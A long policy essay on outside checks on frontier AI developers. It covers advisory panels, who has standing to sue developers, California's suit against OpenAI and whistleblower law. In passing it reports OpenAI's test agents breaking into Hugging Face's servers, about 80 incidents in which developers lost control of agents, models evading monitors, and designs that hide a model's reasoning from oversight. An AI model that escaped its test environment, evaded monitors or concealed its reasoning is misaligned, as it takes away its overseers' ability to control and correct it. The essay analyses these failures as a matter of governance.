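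The earlier *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) covered 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015 and found that when the FDA and its advisers disagreed, the FDA was usually stricter. The studies conflict less than they seem to, because the earlier one followed each case for only a year. RAPS's *When FDA and advisory committees disagree* notes that of the 48 new products the FDA at first turned down against its advisers' recommendations, 29 later won approval.

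The FDA could match its committees' advice 88 percent of the time even if they had no influence on it. Suppose the evidence for each drug points one way, and the agency and the committee each read it correctly 94 percent of the time, with independent mistakes. They would then agree in 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 of cases, or about 89 percent.

Daval and colleagues recognise that the advisers may persuade the FDA or may simply predict what it was going to do. The FDA may also arrange a meeting to favour the answer it wants. It chooses the wording of the question, which varied a lot between meetings, and it can add temporary voting members for a particular drug. A better test of influence would compare the FDA's view just before each meeting with its final decision.

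The FDA also has a lot of control over which drugs the committees see. Since 2007 the law has required it to refer each drug with a new active ingredient to a committee or explain why it didn't, but this has done little to keep the committees involved. The share of new drugs that went to a committee before approval fell from 55 percent in 2010 to 6 percent in 2021, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee*. The agency may have saved the meetings for hard cases, or avoided advice it didn't want. The review *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* leans towards the second explanation.

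Rejecting advice can still be expensive. In June 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, after ten of eleven advisers had voted against it, and several of them resigned. The following year Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, restricted payment for the drug largely to patients in clinical trials, and the manufacturer eventually gave it up. Medicare made its own assessment of the evidence, but the public vote made the approval much harder to defend. (One of the advisers who resigned, Aaron Kesselheim, is an author of the 2010 to 2021 study, although its counts come from public records that anyone can check.)

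### The EU's scientific panel

The panel that advises the EU's AI Office, unlike Google's council, can raise a subject without being asked. The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 experts on 1 June 2026, according to its announcement *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They applied through a public call and serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew.

The experts must be independent of AI developers, declare their interests publicly and sign a confidentiality declaration. According to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*, most are academics, no country may have more than three nationals on the panel, and at least four-fifths of the members should come from EU countries or close partners (European Commission (2025)). These rules help separate the panel from the companies, but they also allow at most three Americans among its 60 members,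 although most frontier developers are American.

The panel's strongest tool is the "qualified alert". The panel can send one to the AI Office if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU, or meets the conditions for "systemic risk", which would subject it to the strictest duties. The alert must include the facts and the panel's reasons. After informing a board of national representatives, the Commission may then use its powers to demand documents or evaluate the model, but the AI Act doesn't oblige it to do so.

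*EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that in July 2025 the Commission planned to rely on these alerts for a year, until its full powers over developers began in August 2026. But it didn't appoint the panel until ten months into that year, so nobody could have sent an alert before then.

The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers had lost control of their models. No qualified alert appears to have become public so far, but the panel may have sent one, since the Act doesn't require the Commission to publish alerts. If the Commission had to publish each alert, or at least its reply, within a few months, the absence of a published alert would be much stronger evidence that the panel hadn't sent one.

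### OpenAI's councils

OpenAI has announced at least two standing groups of outside advisers:

- The Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, which dates from October 2025, has eight members, mostly researchers in psychology and mental health. It advises on what healthy use of AI looks like, especially for young people.
- The Frontier Risk Council, announced in December 2025, brings in experienced security specialists. It was to start with cybersecurity and advise on where useful abilities end and likely misuse begins.

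Neither council can block a decision, and OpenAI said when it introduced the first that it remained responsible for its own choices. Neither appears to have published any advice. OpenAI can work more openly, as it did in 2025, when a temporary commission on the future of its nonprofit published a full report.

In March 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's well-being council had unanimously opposed the company's plan to allow erotic conversations in ChatGPT. OpenAI reportedly shelved the plan later that month. The council's advice may have contributed, but so may the press coverage and the concerns staff and investors had raised. Without a published record, outsiders can't tell how much each of these mattered, and without a leak they would probably never have heard of the council's objection.

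OpenAI ran cyberattack tests in July without its usual safeguards. The Frontier Risk Council would have been an obvious group to ask beforehand, but it isn't publicly known whether OpenAI asked it.

### Which features made a difference?

| Panel | Did the decision-maker have to consult it? | Could the public read its advice? | Clearest sign of an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's council | No | Google planned a summary | None |
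| Axon's board | Axon had promised to | Once a product was public | Axon withdrew a social media tool |
| Reactor committee | Yes, by law since 1957 | Yes, since 1957 | Better emergency cooling |
| Recombinant DNA committee | Yes, for many trials until 1997 | Yes | Researchers changed a trial, then changed it back |
| FDA committees | No, but the FDA had to explain | Usually | Aduhelm's approval became hard to defend |
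| EU scientific panel | No | Not necessarily | None known |
| OpenAI's councils | No | No | Possibly the shelving of erotic chat |

The panels with the clearest effects had help from a more powerful institution. Congress took the reactor committee's side in 1957, the NIH could withdraw grants, and Medicare could decline to pay for Aduhelm. Axon's ethics board had no such help, and the company faced few immediate consequences when it broke its promise to consult the board. A developer's panel would probably have more influence if it sent its advice to a regulator or a safety committee of the board of directors as well as to the chief executive.

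Requiring decision-makers to consult the panel also seems to matter. The reactor committee kept reviewing applications for decades, while the FDA's committees reviewed fewer and fewer new drugs. Publishing the panel's advice helps mainly after the decision-maker has rejected it.

Seven examples can't establish much more than this. The panels with the strongest legal rights were all public bodies with staff, budgets and decades of practice, so it's hard to say which of these advantages accounts for their results. Famous cases also tend to be failures. If a company drops a bad idea because an adviser objected, it has no reason to say so publicly, and under agreements like Axon's the adviser can't either. Private panels may therefore do more good than the public record shows.

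A developer could, with little effort, partly show whether its panel affects decisions. Before each meeting it would write down what it intended to do and why, and afterwards it would record the panel's advice and the final decision. Once a year it could publish how often the panel disagreed with the plan and how often the plan then changed. These figures would be imperfect, since executives might write down a reckless plan so that they could be seen to give way. But if the panel had disagreed twelve times and no plan had changed, the developer would find it hard to present the panel as a safeguard.

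## Who can take a developer to court over such a decision?

Unlike an advisory panel, a court can force a developer to hand over documents, pay for the harm it caused or stop what it is doing. But a judge will dismiss the case if the person who brought it lacks standing. In US federal courts, standing is hardest to establish for harms that haven't happened yet, which include most of the harms people fear from advanced AI.

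### The federal test

In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the US Supreme Court set out what a plaintiff in a federal court needs:

- Injury: a concrete harm to the plaintiff personally that has already happened or is imminent.
- Causation: a link between that harm and the defendant's conduct, as opposed to the independent choice of somebody else.
- Redress: a good chance that a favourable ruling would repair or prevent the harm.

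The case was about a rule that freed US agencies from consulting wildlife officials on projects abroad. Two members of Defenders of Wildlife had visited the habitats of endangered animals in Egypt and Sri Lanka and hoped to return, but neither had definite plans. The Court decided that an intention to return "some day" didn't show an imminent injury. Congress had passed a law letting "any person" sue, but the Court held that this didn't remove the need for a personal injury, because everyone shares the complaint that the government is breaking the law.

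Hugging Face could easily meet this test, because OpenAI's agents broke into its servers. Someone who fears that a future model will help terrorists build a biological weapon would struggle with all three parts. The attack hasn't happened, it would depend on the terrorists' own choices, and if a court issued an order against one developer, they might use another developer's model.

*Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) made it even harder to sue over future harm. Lawyers, journalists and human rights workers challenged a surveillance law because they expected the government to intercept their conversations with people abroad. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". For the plaintiffs' fear to come true, the government would have had to target one of their contacts, choose to use this particular law, get a judge's approval, succeed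 in the interception and catch a conversation with a plaintiff. Even if each step had an 80 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones had, the chance of all five happening would be only 33 percent.

Some of the plaintiffs had paid to travel so they could talk in person. The Court didn't count those costs, since otherwise anyone could create an injury by spending money because of a remote fear. But it acknowledged in a footnote that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm, and later rulings have kept that alternative.

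The plaintiffs in *Clapper* couldn't find out whether the government was listening to them, because the programme was secret. Someone worried about a model that a developer uses only internally would have much the same problem.

### A case where a small risk was enough

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, fared better in *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), before the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had allowed some continued production of methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer and so exposes people to more ultraviolet light. The EPA estimated that its rule gave each person about a 1 in 129,000 lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer. An industry group that supported the rule put the risk at 1 in 200,000.

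Either risk is tiny for one person, but the NRDC had nearly half a million members. The judges inferred that two to four of them would get cancer because of the rule, and that was enough for standing. The same court had dismissed the case for lack of standing earlier that year, but reversed that decision on rehearing. The NRDC then lost on other grounds.

Could a large advocacy group use this argument against a frontier developer? Take the 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe from the invented example, and suppose that the catastrophe would kill one person in a hundred. For a group with 490,000 members, the figures compare like this:

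| | Methyl bromide, EPA's estimate | Invented AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to each member | 1 in 129,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Expected victims in the group | About 4 | About 10 |
| Chance of at least one victim | About 98% | About 0.2% |

The AI risk is worse for each member and for the group as a whole. But people develop skin cancer more or less independently, so in a large group somebody will almost certainly fall ill. An AI catastrophe is a single event, so a larger membership doesn't make it more likely that at least one member is hurt. A judge who looks at each member's risk would find the AI case stronger, while a judge who asks whether harm to some member is imminent would find it far weaker.

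The second judge would have more support in recent law. A year after the NRDC's case, the same appeals court said that plaintiffs must show both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm, and *Clapper* came later. The NRDC could also rely on estimates from its opponents that were fairly close together, whereas there is no accepted way to calculate the risk from an AI model.

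### Can missing information count as an injury?

In *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), a group of voters wanted the commission to treat a pro-Israel lobbying organisation as a political committee, which would have forced the organisation to disclose its donors and campaign spending. The Supreme Court held that the voters had standing because they lacked information that would help them judge candidates and that, on their reading of the law, they had a right to see. This injury was concrete, so it didn't matter that millions of other voters shared it.

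Congress could use the same approach for AI. If a federal law required developers to publish risk reports and let people sue over missing ones, a security researcher who needed a report for her work might not have to prove that a catastrophe was imminent. She would probably have to explain why she needed it, because in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) the Supreme Court was sceptical of claims about missing information that had no further consequences. If she won, the court would order the developer to publish the report. That order wouldn't stop the model's release, but the report might give someone else grounds to challenge it.

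### The possible claimants

State courts don't have to follow the federal test, and many claims against developers rest on state law. Each kind of claimant has to prove something different:

| Claimant | What the claimant must show | What a court could order |
|---|---|---|
| Injured person | A recognised harm, caused by a defective product or careless conduct | Compensation, and sometimes a change to the product |
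| Shareholder | Bad faith by directors, or failure to weigh the public benefit | Payment to the company, or possibly an order to directors |
| Donor or founder | A gift with enforceable conditions, or another legal interest in the charity | Return of assets to the charity, removal of its leaders |
| State | A violation of a law that the state enforces | An injunction (an order to do or stop something), fines, refunds |
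| Rival | Loss of its own business or property through an unlawful act | Compensation, an injunction against that act |

Injured people have the most familiar claims. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI and Altman of defective design, failure to warn and "negligent undertaking", which means taking on a duty to protect people and then performing it carelessly. A developer's published safety promises could be evidence for that last claim. The San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) combined several suits over the chatbot in one proceeding.

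A person can sue a developer without being its customer. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a woman's claim that a stalker used ChatGPT to produce authoritative-looking documents about her and sent them to her family, colleagues and clients. OpenAI said it was reviewing the complaint and had suspended the relevant accounts. California bars developers from arguing in their defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

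A victim whose losses are only financial may still get nothing. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles, California's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that local businesses couldn't sue the gas company for negligence over lost income alone. If an AI agent shut down a payment company, thousands of shops that couldn't take payments might be in the same position.

### Shareholders

Shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it. Under Delaware law, they must show either that directors made no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board, or that the directors knowingly ignored its warnings. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let such a claim proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream company whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no committee or regular procedure for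 food safety.

OpenAI and Anthropic both have board committees on safety, so shareholders would have trouble showing that the boards had no reporting system. They would instead have to prove that warnings reached the directors. In the Hugging Face case, the warning signs from May apparently hadn't even reached the leaders in charge in July. Directors who set up a reporting system in good faith may therefore avoid liability because the warnings never reached them.

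Any damages would go to the company, because the claim is for harm to it. In 2021, after two crashes of the 737 MAX, Boeing's directors settled one of these cases for $237.5 million, paid by their insurers. Boeing also agreed to add a director with aviation safety experience, which may matter more to passengers than the money.

Shareholders of a public benefit corporation can also sue its directors for failing to balance profit against the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. They must together own at least 2 percent of the shares or, if the company is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* put OpenAI's value at $852 billion, so 2 percent would be about $17 billion. If OpenAI were listed, the threshold would fall to $2 million, which a small fund could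 meet.

Such a suit would be hard to win, because a decision by informed directors without a conflict of interest stands unless no person of sound judgement would approve it. The people who are supposed to benefit can't sue under this rule unless they own enough shares, and little case law shows what a court would order.

### Musk v. OpenAI

A charity is supposed to benefit the public, so the state's attorney general normally enforces its promises. Otherwise, anyone who had given $20 could sue a charity over its strategy. A donor can sometimes sue if the gift came with enforceable conditions, and current directors usually can too.

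Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI but left its board in 2018, so he based his right to sue mainly on his gifts. He had given $38 million and argued that he did so on the understanding that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. OpenAI denied that the money came with any such commitment. It also argued that Musk couldn't sue over gifts that had passed through intermediary funds, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let the case go to trial in January 2026. She was concerned that the terms of many charitable gifts would otherwise become impossible to enforce.

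Musk had also asked California's attorney general to join him, which would have made his own standing matter much less. The office refused in 2025, telling his lawyers that it didn't see how the suit served the public interest and that Musk seemed to want OpenAI's assets for himself. He had recently led a bid to buy them, and his company xAI competes with OpenAI.

According to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026), Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, undo the company's restructuring, and make the defendants pay more than $130 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit. On 18 May 2026, after about 90 minutes of deliberation, a jury found that he had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims.

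Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, as The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* explains. He said he would appeal the ruling, and he is right that it doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke its promises.

Even if Musk had sued in time, the court might not have reversed OpenAI's restructuring. The judge had earlier refused to halt it before trial, calling such an order "extraordinary and rarely granted". Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* adds that she seemed reluctant to undo the work of the attorneys general who negotiated with OpenAI.

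The trial did produce information that no disclosure law would have required, including hundreds of pages of private emails, messages and notes, and Brockman's diaries. But the case was about OpenAI's structure and money, and a founder with a grievance may have little interest in whether a particular model was safe to release.

### Rivals

Musk's company xAI had no more success when it sued OpenAI as a competitor, accusing it of obtaining trade secrets through former xAI employees. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that in June 2026 a federal judge found xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI induced an engineer to steal the secrets. The judge didn't allow xAI to amend its complaint again, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*.

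A rival could come closer to challenging a safety decision by suing for false advertising. If a developer falsely claimed that its model had passed a security test, a competitor that lost sales as a result could sue. A court might order the developer to stop making the claim and pay compensation, but the developer could keep selling the model with honest advertising. Rivals have the expertise and money that most other plaintiffs lack, but they would rarely challenge a practice that they also follow.

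### California's suit against OpenAI

A state can sue without showing that it was itself injured. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 in the name of the people of California. His complaint, *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, names the Foundation and the company it controls as defendants and makes two claims.

The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI let its agents enter other people's systems without permission and misled the public about how safely it tested them. Public nuisance law covers unreasonable interference with the rights of a whole community. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains the state's argument that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the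 testing's social value.

OpenAI agrees with some of the facts but disputes what they say about the company:

| Subject | California's allegation | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | It was foreseeable, because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight | The attack happened and was a "warning shot", but every major laboratory has found this kind of problem |
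| Other incidents | OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times in testing | It has reviewed model activity, notified affected organisations and published findings |
| Safety promises | OpenAI assured the public of strict control while it ignored or missed warning signs | It has strengthened its safeguards and takes misalignment seriously |
| The investigation | OpenAI "stonewalled", sending mostly public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages | It has engaged constructively and will keep sharing information |

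The state says the figure of 80 came from OpenAI itself, and Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI had disclosed only 27 such incidents publicly. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which could give the impression of 80 similar attacks, but a loss of control might be much less serious, such as an agent visiting a website it was supposed to avoid. A court could make OpenAI describe each incident under oath, which would be more useful than the total.

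The state wants an injunction that would make OpenAI monitor its agents and test them in secure environments. It also wants refunds, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and up to $2,500 from each of the two defendants for each violation. If a judge counted one violation per incident, 80 incidents would cost OpenAI at most $400,000, so the injunction matters much more than the fines. A company that disobeys an injunction is in contempt of court, and the judge can impose further penalties until it complies.

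Nuisance law is useful here because a judge can order a company to remove a danger before it hurts more people. California used it successfully against lead paint makers, who agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million towards making homes safer. But Oklahoma's highest court rejected a similar claim against an opioid maker in 2021, partly because it thought judges shouldn't use nuisance law to regulate products. OpenAI could make the same argument about AI.

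No court had ruled on any of the allegations by 17 November, and no ruling appears to have followed since.

The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI in June and wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists ten claims, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. In September, Florida asked for an order barring OpenAI from building new models without outside supervision. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the request is still pending. If the judge grants it, the court will impose a form of outside review that no American legislature has required.

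Eight more states sued OpenAI in October over harm to ChatGPT users. They want fines and a court order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. It's hard to see how a judge would decide whether OpenAI had met that condition, since researchers don't agree on how to test for alignment.

### A private suit to stop everyone

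On 12 November, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to halt the development of new models at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI (Associated Press' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX* (2026)). The nonprofits rely on the same two areas of law as Bonta. They want each company immediately banned from developing or deploying any system more capable than its current best, according to Athrappully's *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (2026).

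Since 2004, the Unfair Competition Law has required private plaintiffs, but not Bonta, to have lost money or property because of the practice they object to. UA.News' *US lawsuit seeks to halt development of new AI models* mentions the nonprofits' claim that they must divert resources to nearly daily crises linked to AI.

Spending resources to oppose a decision probably would not give the four nonprofits the right to sue in federal court. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled that doctors' groups could not gain the right to challenge rules on an abortion pill simply by spending money to oppose them. But in 2023 California's Supreme Court let a medical association sue an insurer after the association's staff had spent time countering the insurer's policy. The nonprofits may therefore have a better chance in state court in San Francisco than in federal court, provided they spent the resources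 on something other than the lawsuit.

The nonprofits would still have to persuade a judge to stop a whole industry because of harms that mostly haven't happened yet. The judge would also have to define "more capable". A new model might be better at mathematics and worse at hacking, so a developer could argue for months about which tests to use. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra five days after they sued.

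### Who can enforce the disclosure laws?

Only California's attorney general can sue for fines under SB 53, and New York's attorney general can enforce the RAISE Act in court. Neither law lets members of the public sue a developer for publishing a vague framework or leaving out a test result. Someone who lost money because of a false safety report could try to use a violation of SB 53 as the "unlawful" practice in an unfair competition suit, but it's unclear whether a court would allow that.

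In the EU, the Commission has the sole power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Companies that build products on a model can send the Commission a complaint about its developer. The Act is also on the list of laws that approved consumer organisations can enforce through collective suits, but nobody knows yet how far those suits could challenge a developer's safety decisions.

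Almost nobody can challenge the Commission if it does nothing. Under the EU treaties, someone challenging a decision addressed to another party must usually show that it is of "direct and individual concern" to them. In *Plaumann v. Commission* (1963), the EU's Court of Justice took this to mean that the decision must affect the claimant because of something that sets them apart from everyone else. Plaumann, a clementine importer, challenged a decision on import duties and lost because anyone could have started importing clementines.

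The court still applies this test. In 2021 it turned away families from several countries who argued that the EU's climate targets were too weak to protect them. Climate change affected each of them differently, but that didn't set them apart in the way the test requires.

An AI developer that the Commission fines can appeal because the decision is addressed to it, but a hospital that thinks the Commission should have stopped a dangerous model generally can't bring a case. Having a large number of potential victims helped the NRDC in its Washington case, but it would count against a challenger in the EU courts in Luxembourg. The EU has relaxed its rules on who can sue in environmental law, and it could do the same for AI. Qualifying environmental groups can ask the Commission to review its own act and go to court if they disagree with the answer.

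### Should more people be able to sue?

One proposal is a citizen suit, which lets private people enforce a public law. Many American environmental laws allow such suits. The plaintiff typically gives the government and the polluter 60 days' notice, and can't go ahead if the government is already prosecuting the case diligently. Any fines go to the government, but the court can make the polluter pay the plaintiff's legal costs. A federal law on AI would have to satisfy *Lujan*, while a state could let more people sue in its own courts.

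Another option is a public advocate, an official whose job is to bring cases on behalf of people exposed to the risk. Many states have a similar office for electricity prices. California's Public Advocates Office has its own engineers and economists, can inspect utilities' records and argues for customers when a utility wants to raise prices. An advocate in AI cases wouldn't need to find a plaintiff who had already been harmed, at least in state court, and could read documents that would be dangerous to publish.

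The strongest evidence that open access to the courts can be abused comes from California itself. The Unfair Competition Law once let anyone sue on behalf of the general public without having lost anything. Some lawyers used this to threaten thousands of small businesses, such as car repair shops, over trivial violations and then demand settlements. Voters ended the practice with a ballot measure in 2004. Frontier developers can afford lawyers more easily than repair shops can, but rivals or opponents of AI in general could still use weak claims to slow them down.

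Delay would be expensive if judges often stopped releases while considering a case. In the invented example, a ten-week injunction would cost society half of its $4 billion gain, so it would be worthwhile only if it cut the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.02 percentage points.

Without an injunction, though, a suit is likely to come too late. Musk's case took more than two years to reach a verdict, while OpenAI replaced GPT-6.1 with GPT-6.2 in less than two months. Even the usual 60-day notice period would be too long for most releases.

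Judges also know little about AI. They regularly decide cases about medicine and engineering with the help of expert witnesses, and they can appoint neutral experts of their own. But those fields mostly have accepted standards for judging a decision. A judge who had to decide whether GPT-6 Astra was too good at evading its monitors would have to choose between experts who disagree about the standard itself.

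All three objections are much weaker if the suit is about a clear procedural duty. A judge doesn't need to understand a model to determine whether the developer published a required report, kept the full version or answered a warning in writing. The case could be quick, and the usual remedy would be to make the developer do what it should have done. Citizen suits seem appropriate for such duties, and *Akins* suggests that the federal courts would hear some of these suits.

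A public advocate would be better placed to bring the harder cases, such as a claim that a developer knowingly tested dangerous agents without proper isolation. The advocate could see confidential evidence and, with a limited budget, would have to choose cases carefully. But a governor could appoint an advocate who never sues, just as voters could elect an attorney general who never sues. If private parties could also sue over missing reports, outsiders would have a way to get information when both officials prefer not to ask for it.

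## What protects employees who speak to outsiders?

A court or regulator can demand a document only if it has some reason to think the document exists, and often only an employee can supply that reason. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing, and the executives replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this account to a letter from members of Congress, who cite The New York Times. The members add that OpenAI's 31 August reply to an earlier congressional letter didn't mention the warnings.

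A reviewer who relies on a file that the company selected may never notice that results are missing. If she receives 200 test results, she can check all of them without learning that the company ran 230 tests. Someone who ran the other 30 could tell her. Employees can be mistaken or hold a grudge, and many know only their own part of the company, but the reviewer doesn't have to believe a tip to ask for the missing results.

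### What SB 53 protects

The whistleblower chapter of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bars a frontier developer from punishing employees for certain reports, or from using a policy or contract, such as a confidentiality agreement, to prevent those reports.

The fullest protection goes to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The term could cover everyone who works on information security, or only the few people who work on catastrophic risk. A court may have to decide which reading is right, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, although developers often use contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour.

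A covered employee can report that the developer has violated SB 53's disclosure rules. She can also report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. She needs reasonable cause to believe what she reports, but it doesn't have to turn out to be true.

The danger has to be catastrophic as SB 53 defines it, and it has to arise from a model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a risk of 49 deaths apparently wouldn't count, because the threshold is more than 50, whereas New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person.

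The employee can report the problem to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above her, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct it. The law doesn't define "federal authority", and the term may not include members of Congress. Journalists and outside evaluators aren't on the list.

Other employees can still rely on California's older whistleblower law, which protects anyone on staff who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency or a manager. A programmer outside the safety teams is therefore protected for reporting that the company broke SB 53, but not for reporting something dangerous yet legal.

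Large developers must also run an internal channel that lets covered employees report anonymously. The company must update the employee monthly. At least once a quarter, it must share reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in the report. A report made in late May about agents reaching the internet could have got to OpenAI's directors before the July attack, but the quarterly schedule would also have allowed the company to wait until August. The law does not expressly stop a company from trying to work out who sent a report, which may be easy if only five people knew the facts.

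An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. She has to show that her protected report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the dismissal will discourage her colleagues from speaking up. If she wins, the judge can make the company pay her lawyers.

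These rules are fairly generous to the employee, but the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation. A company with $500 million in yearly revenue, the threshold for SB 53's "large" category, takes in that much about every ten minutes.

### Europe's rules and the bill in Congress

European law protects more people. The EU's general whistleblower directive, which has applied to violations of the AI Act since August 2026, covers contractors, job applicants and whistleblowers' relatives who might face retaliation. The Institute for Law & AI thinks protecting relatives would be useful in the San Francisco area, where both spouses often work in AI.

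Since November 2025, people with a work connection to a developer have been able to report anonymously through an online tool run by the European Commission's AI Office. In some cases they can also go public and keep their legal protection, mainly if the authorities haven't acted in time or the danger is imminent. An engineer in San Francisco could presumably use the tool, but European law would do little to stop a California employer from dismissing her.

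The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would fill several gaps in California's law. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with five colleagues from both parties. As Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, it would protect contractors and former employees as well as current ones, and they would only have to act in good faith. The bill covers failures to respond to substantial dangers as well as violations of law, according to *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025).

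The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would let workers take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and a worker who suffered retaliation could get the job back and receive double the lost pay (Legisletter's *S. 1792*). Twenty-two groups wrote to ask the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for the bill to support it. The bill was still in that committee in July 2026 (PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*).

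The three sets of rules would treat some typical reports like this:

| Report | California now | EU now, for staff in Europe | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety researcher tells an authority about a legal practice that could kill hundreds at once | Protected | Protected only if the practice defeats the purpose of EU rules | Protected |
| A programmer outside the safety teams reports the same practice | Probably not protected | As above | Protected |
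| A contractor reports a violation of AI law | Probably not protected | Protected | Protected if it violates federal law or leaves a substantial danger unaddressed |
| A researcher tells METR that a test result is missing | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

Whether a dangerous practice is legal in California depends partly on what the developer promised in its safety framework. Employees can safely report more violations if the framework is precise. If it is vague about isolating agents, an engineer who sees them reach the internet can't point to a broken promise, and would have to argue that a catastrophe was possible.

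None of these rules would protect the researcher who speaks to METR, even if her employer invited METR in and it needs her information to do its job. METR is a private organisation, and the rules don't list it as a recipient of protected disclosures. The Institute for Law & AI adds that SB 53 doesn't protect the evaluators from retaliation either.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers at OpenAI, were worried that companies were considering designs that would let a model reason at greater length without writing its thoughts down. No law forbids such designs, which would make models harder to monitor. Korbak and Balesni had led a well-known 2025 paper on why developers should preserve a readable chain of thought, and Wang was a co-author.

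The fullest account of what followed is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a proposal for companies to agree not to use such designs. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI allowed him to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

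On 1 September The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the reporting "confused". Within weeks the company was investigating a leak, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some of the researchers had set their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to disappear. A week later, around the end of September, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

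Each of them describes a different explanation:

- Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation. He says the company told him orally that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong.
- Balesni says OpenAI told him that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations.
- Wang says the reason was her access to an executive's email. She had needed it for earlier work and had asked the company to remove it nearly a year before. She says she then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported this immediately.

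All three fired researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to reporters. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says he believes the real reason he was fired was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor models.

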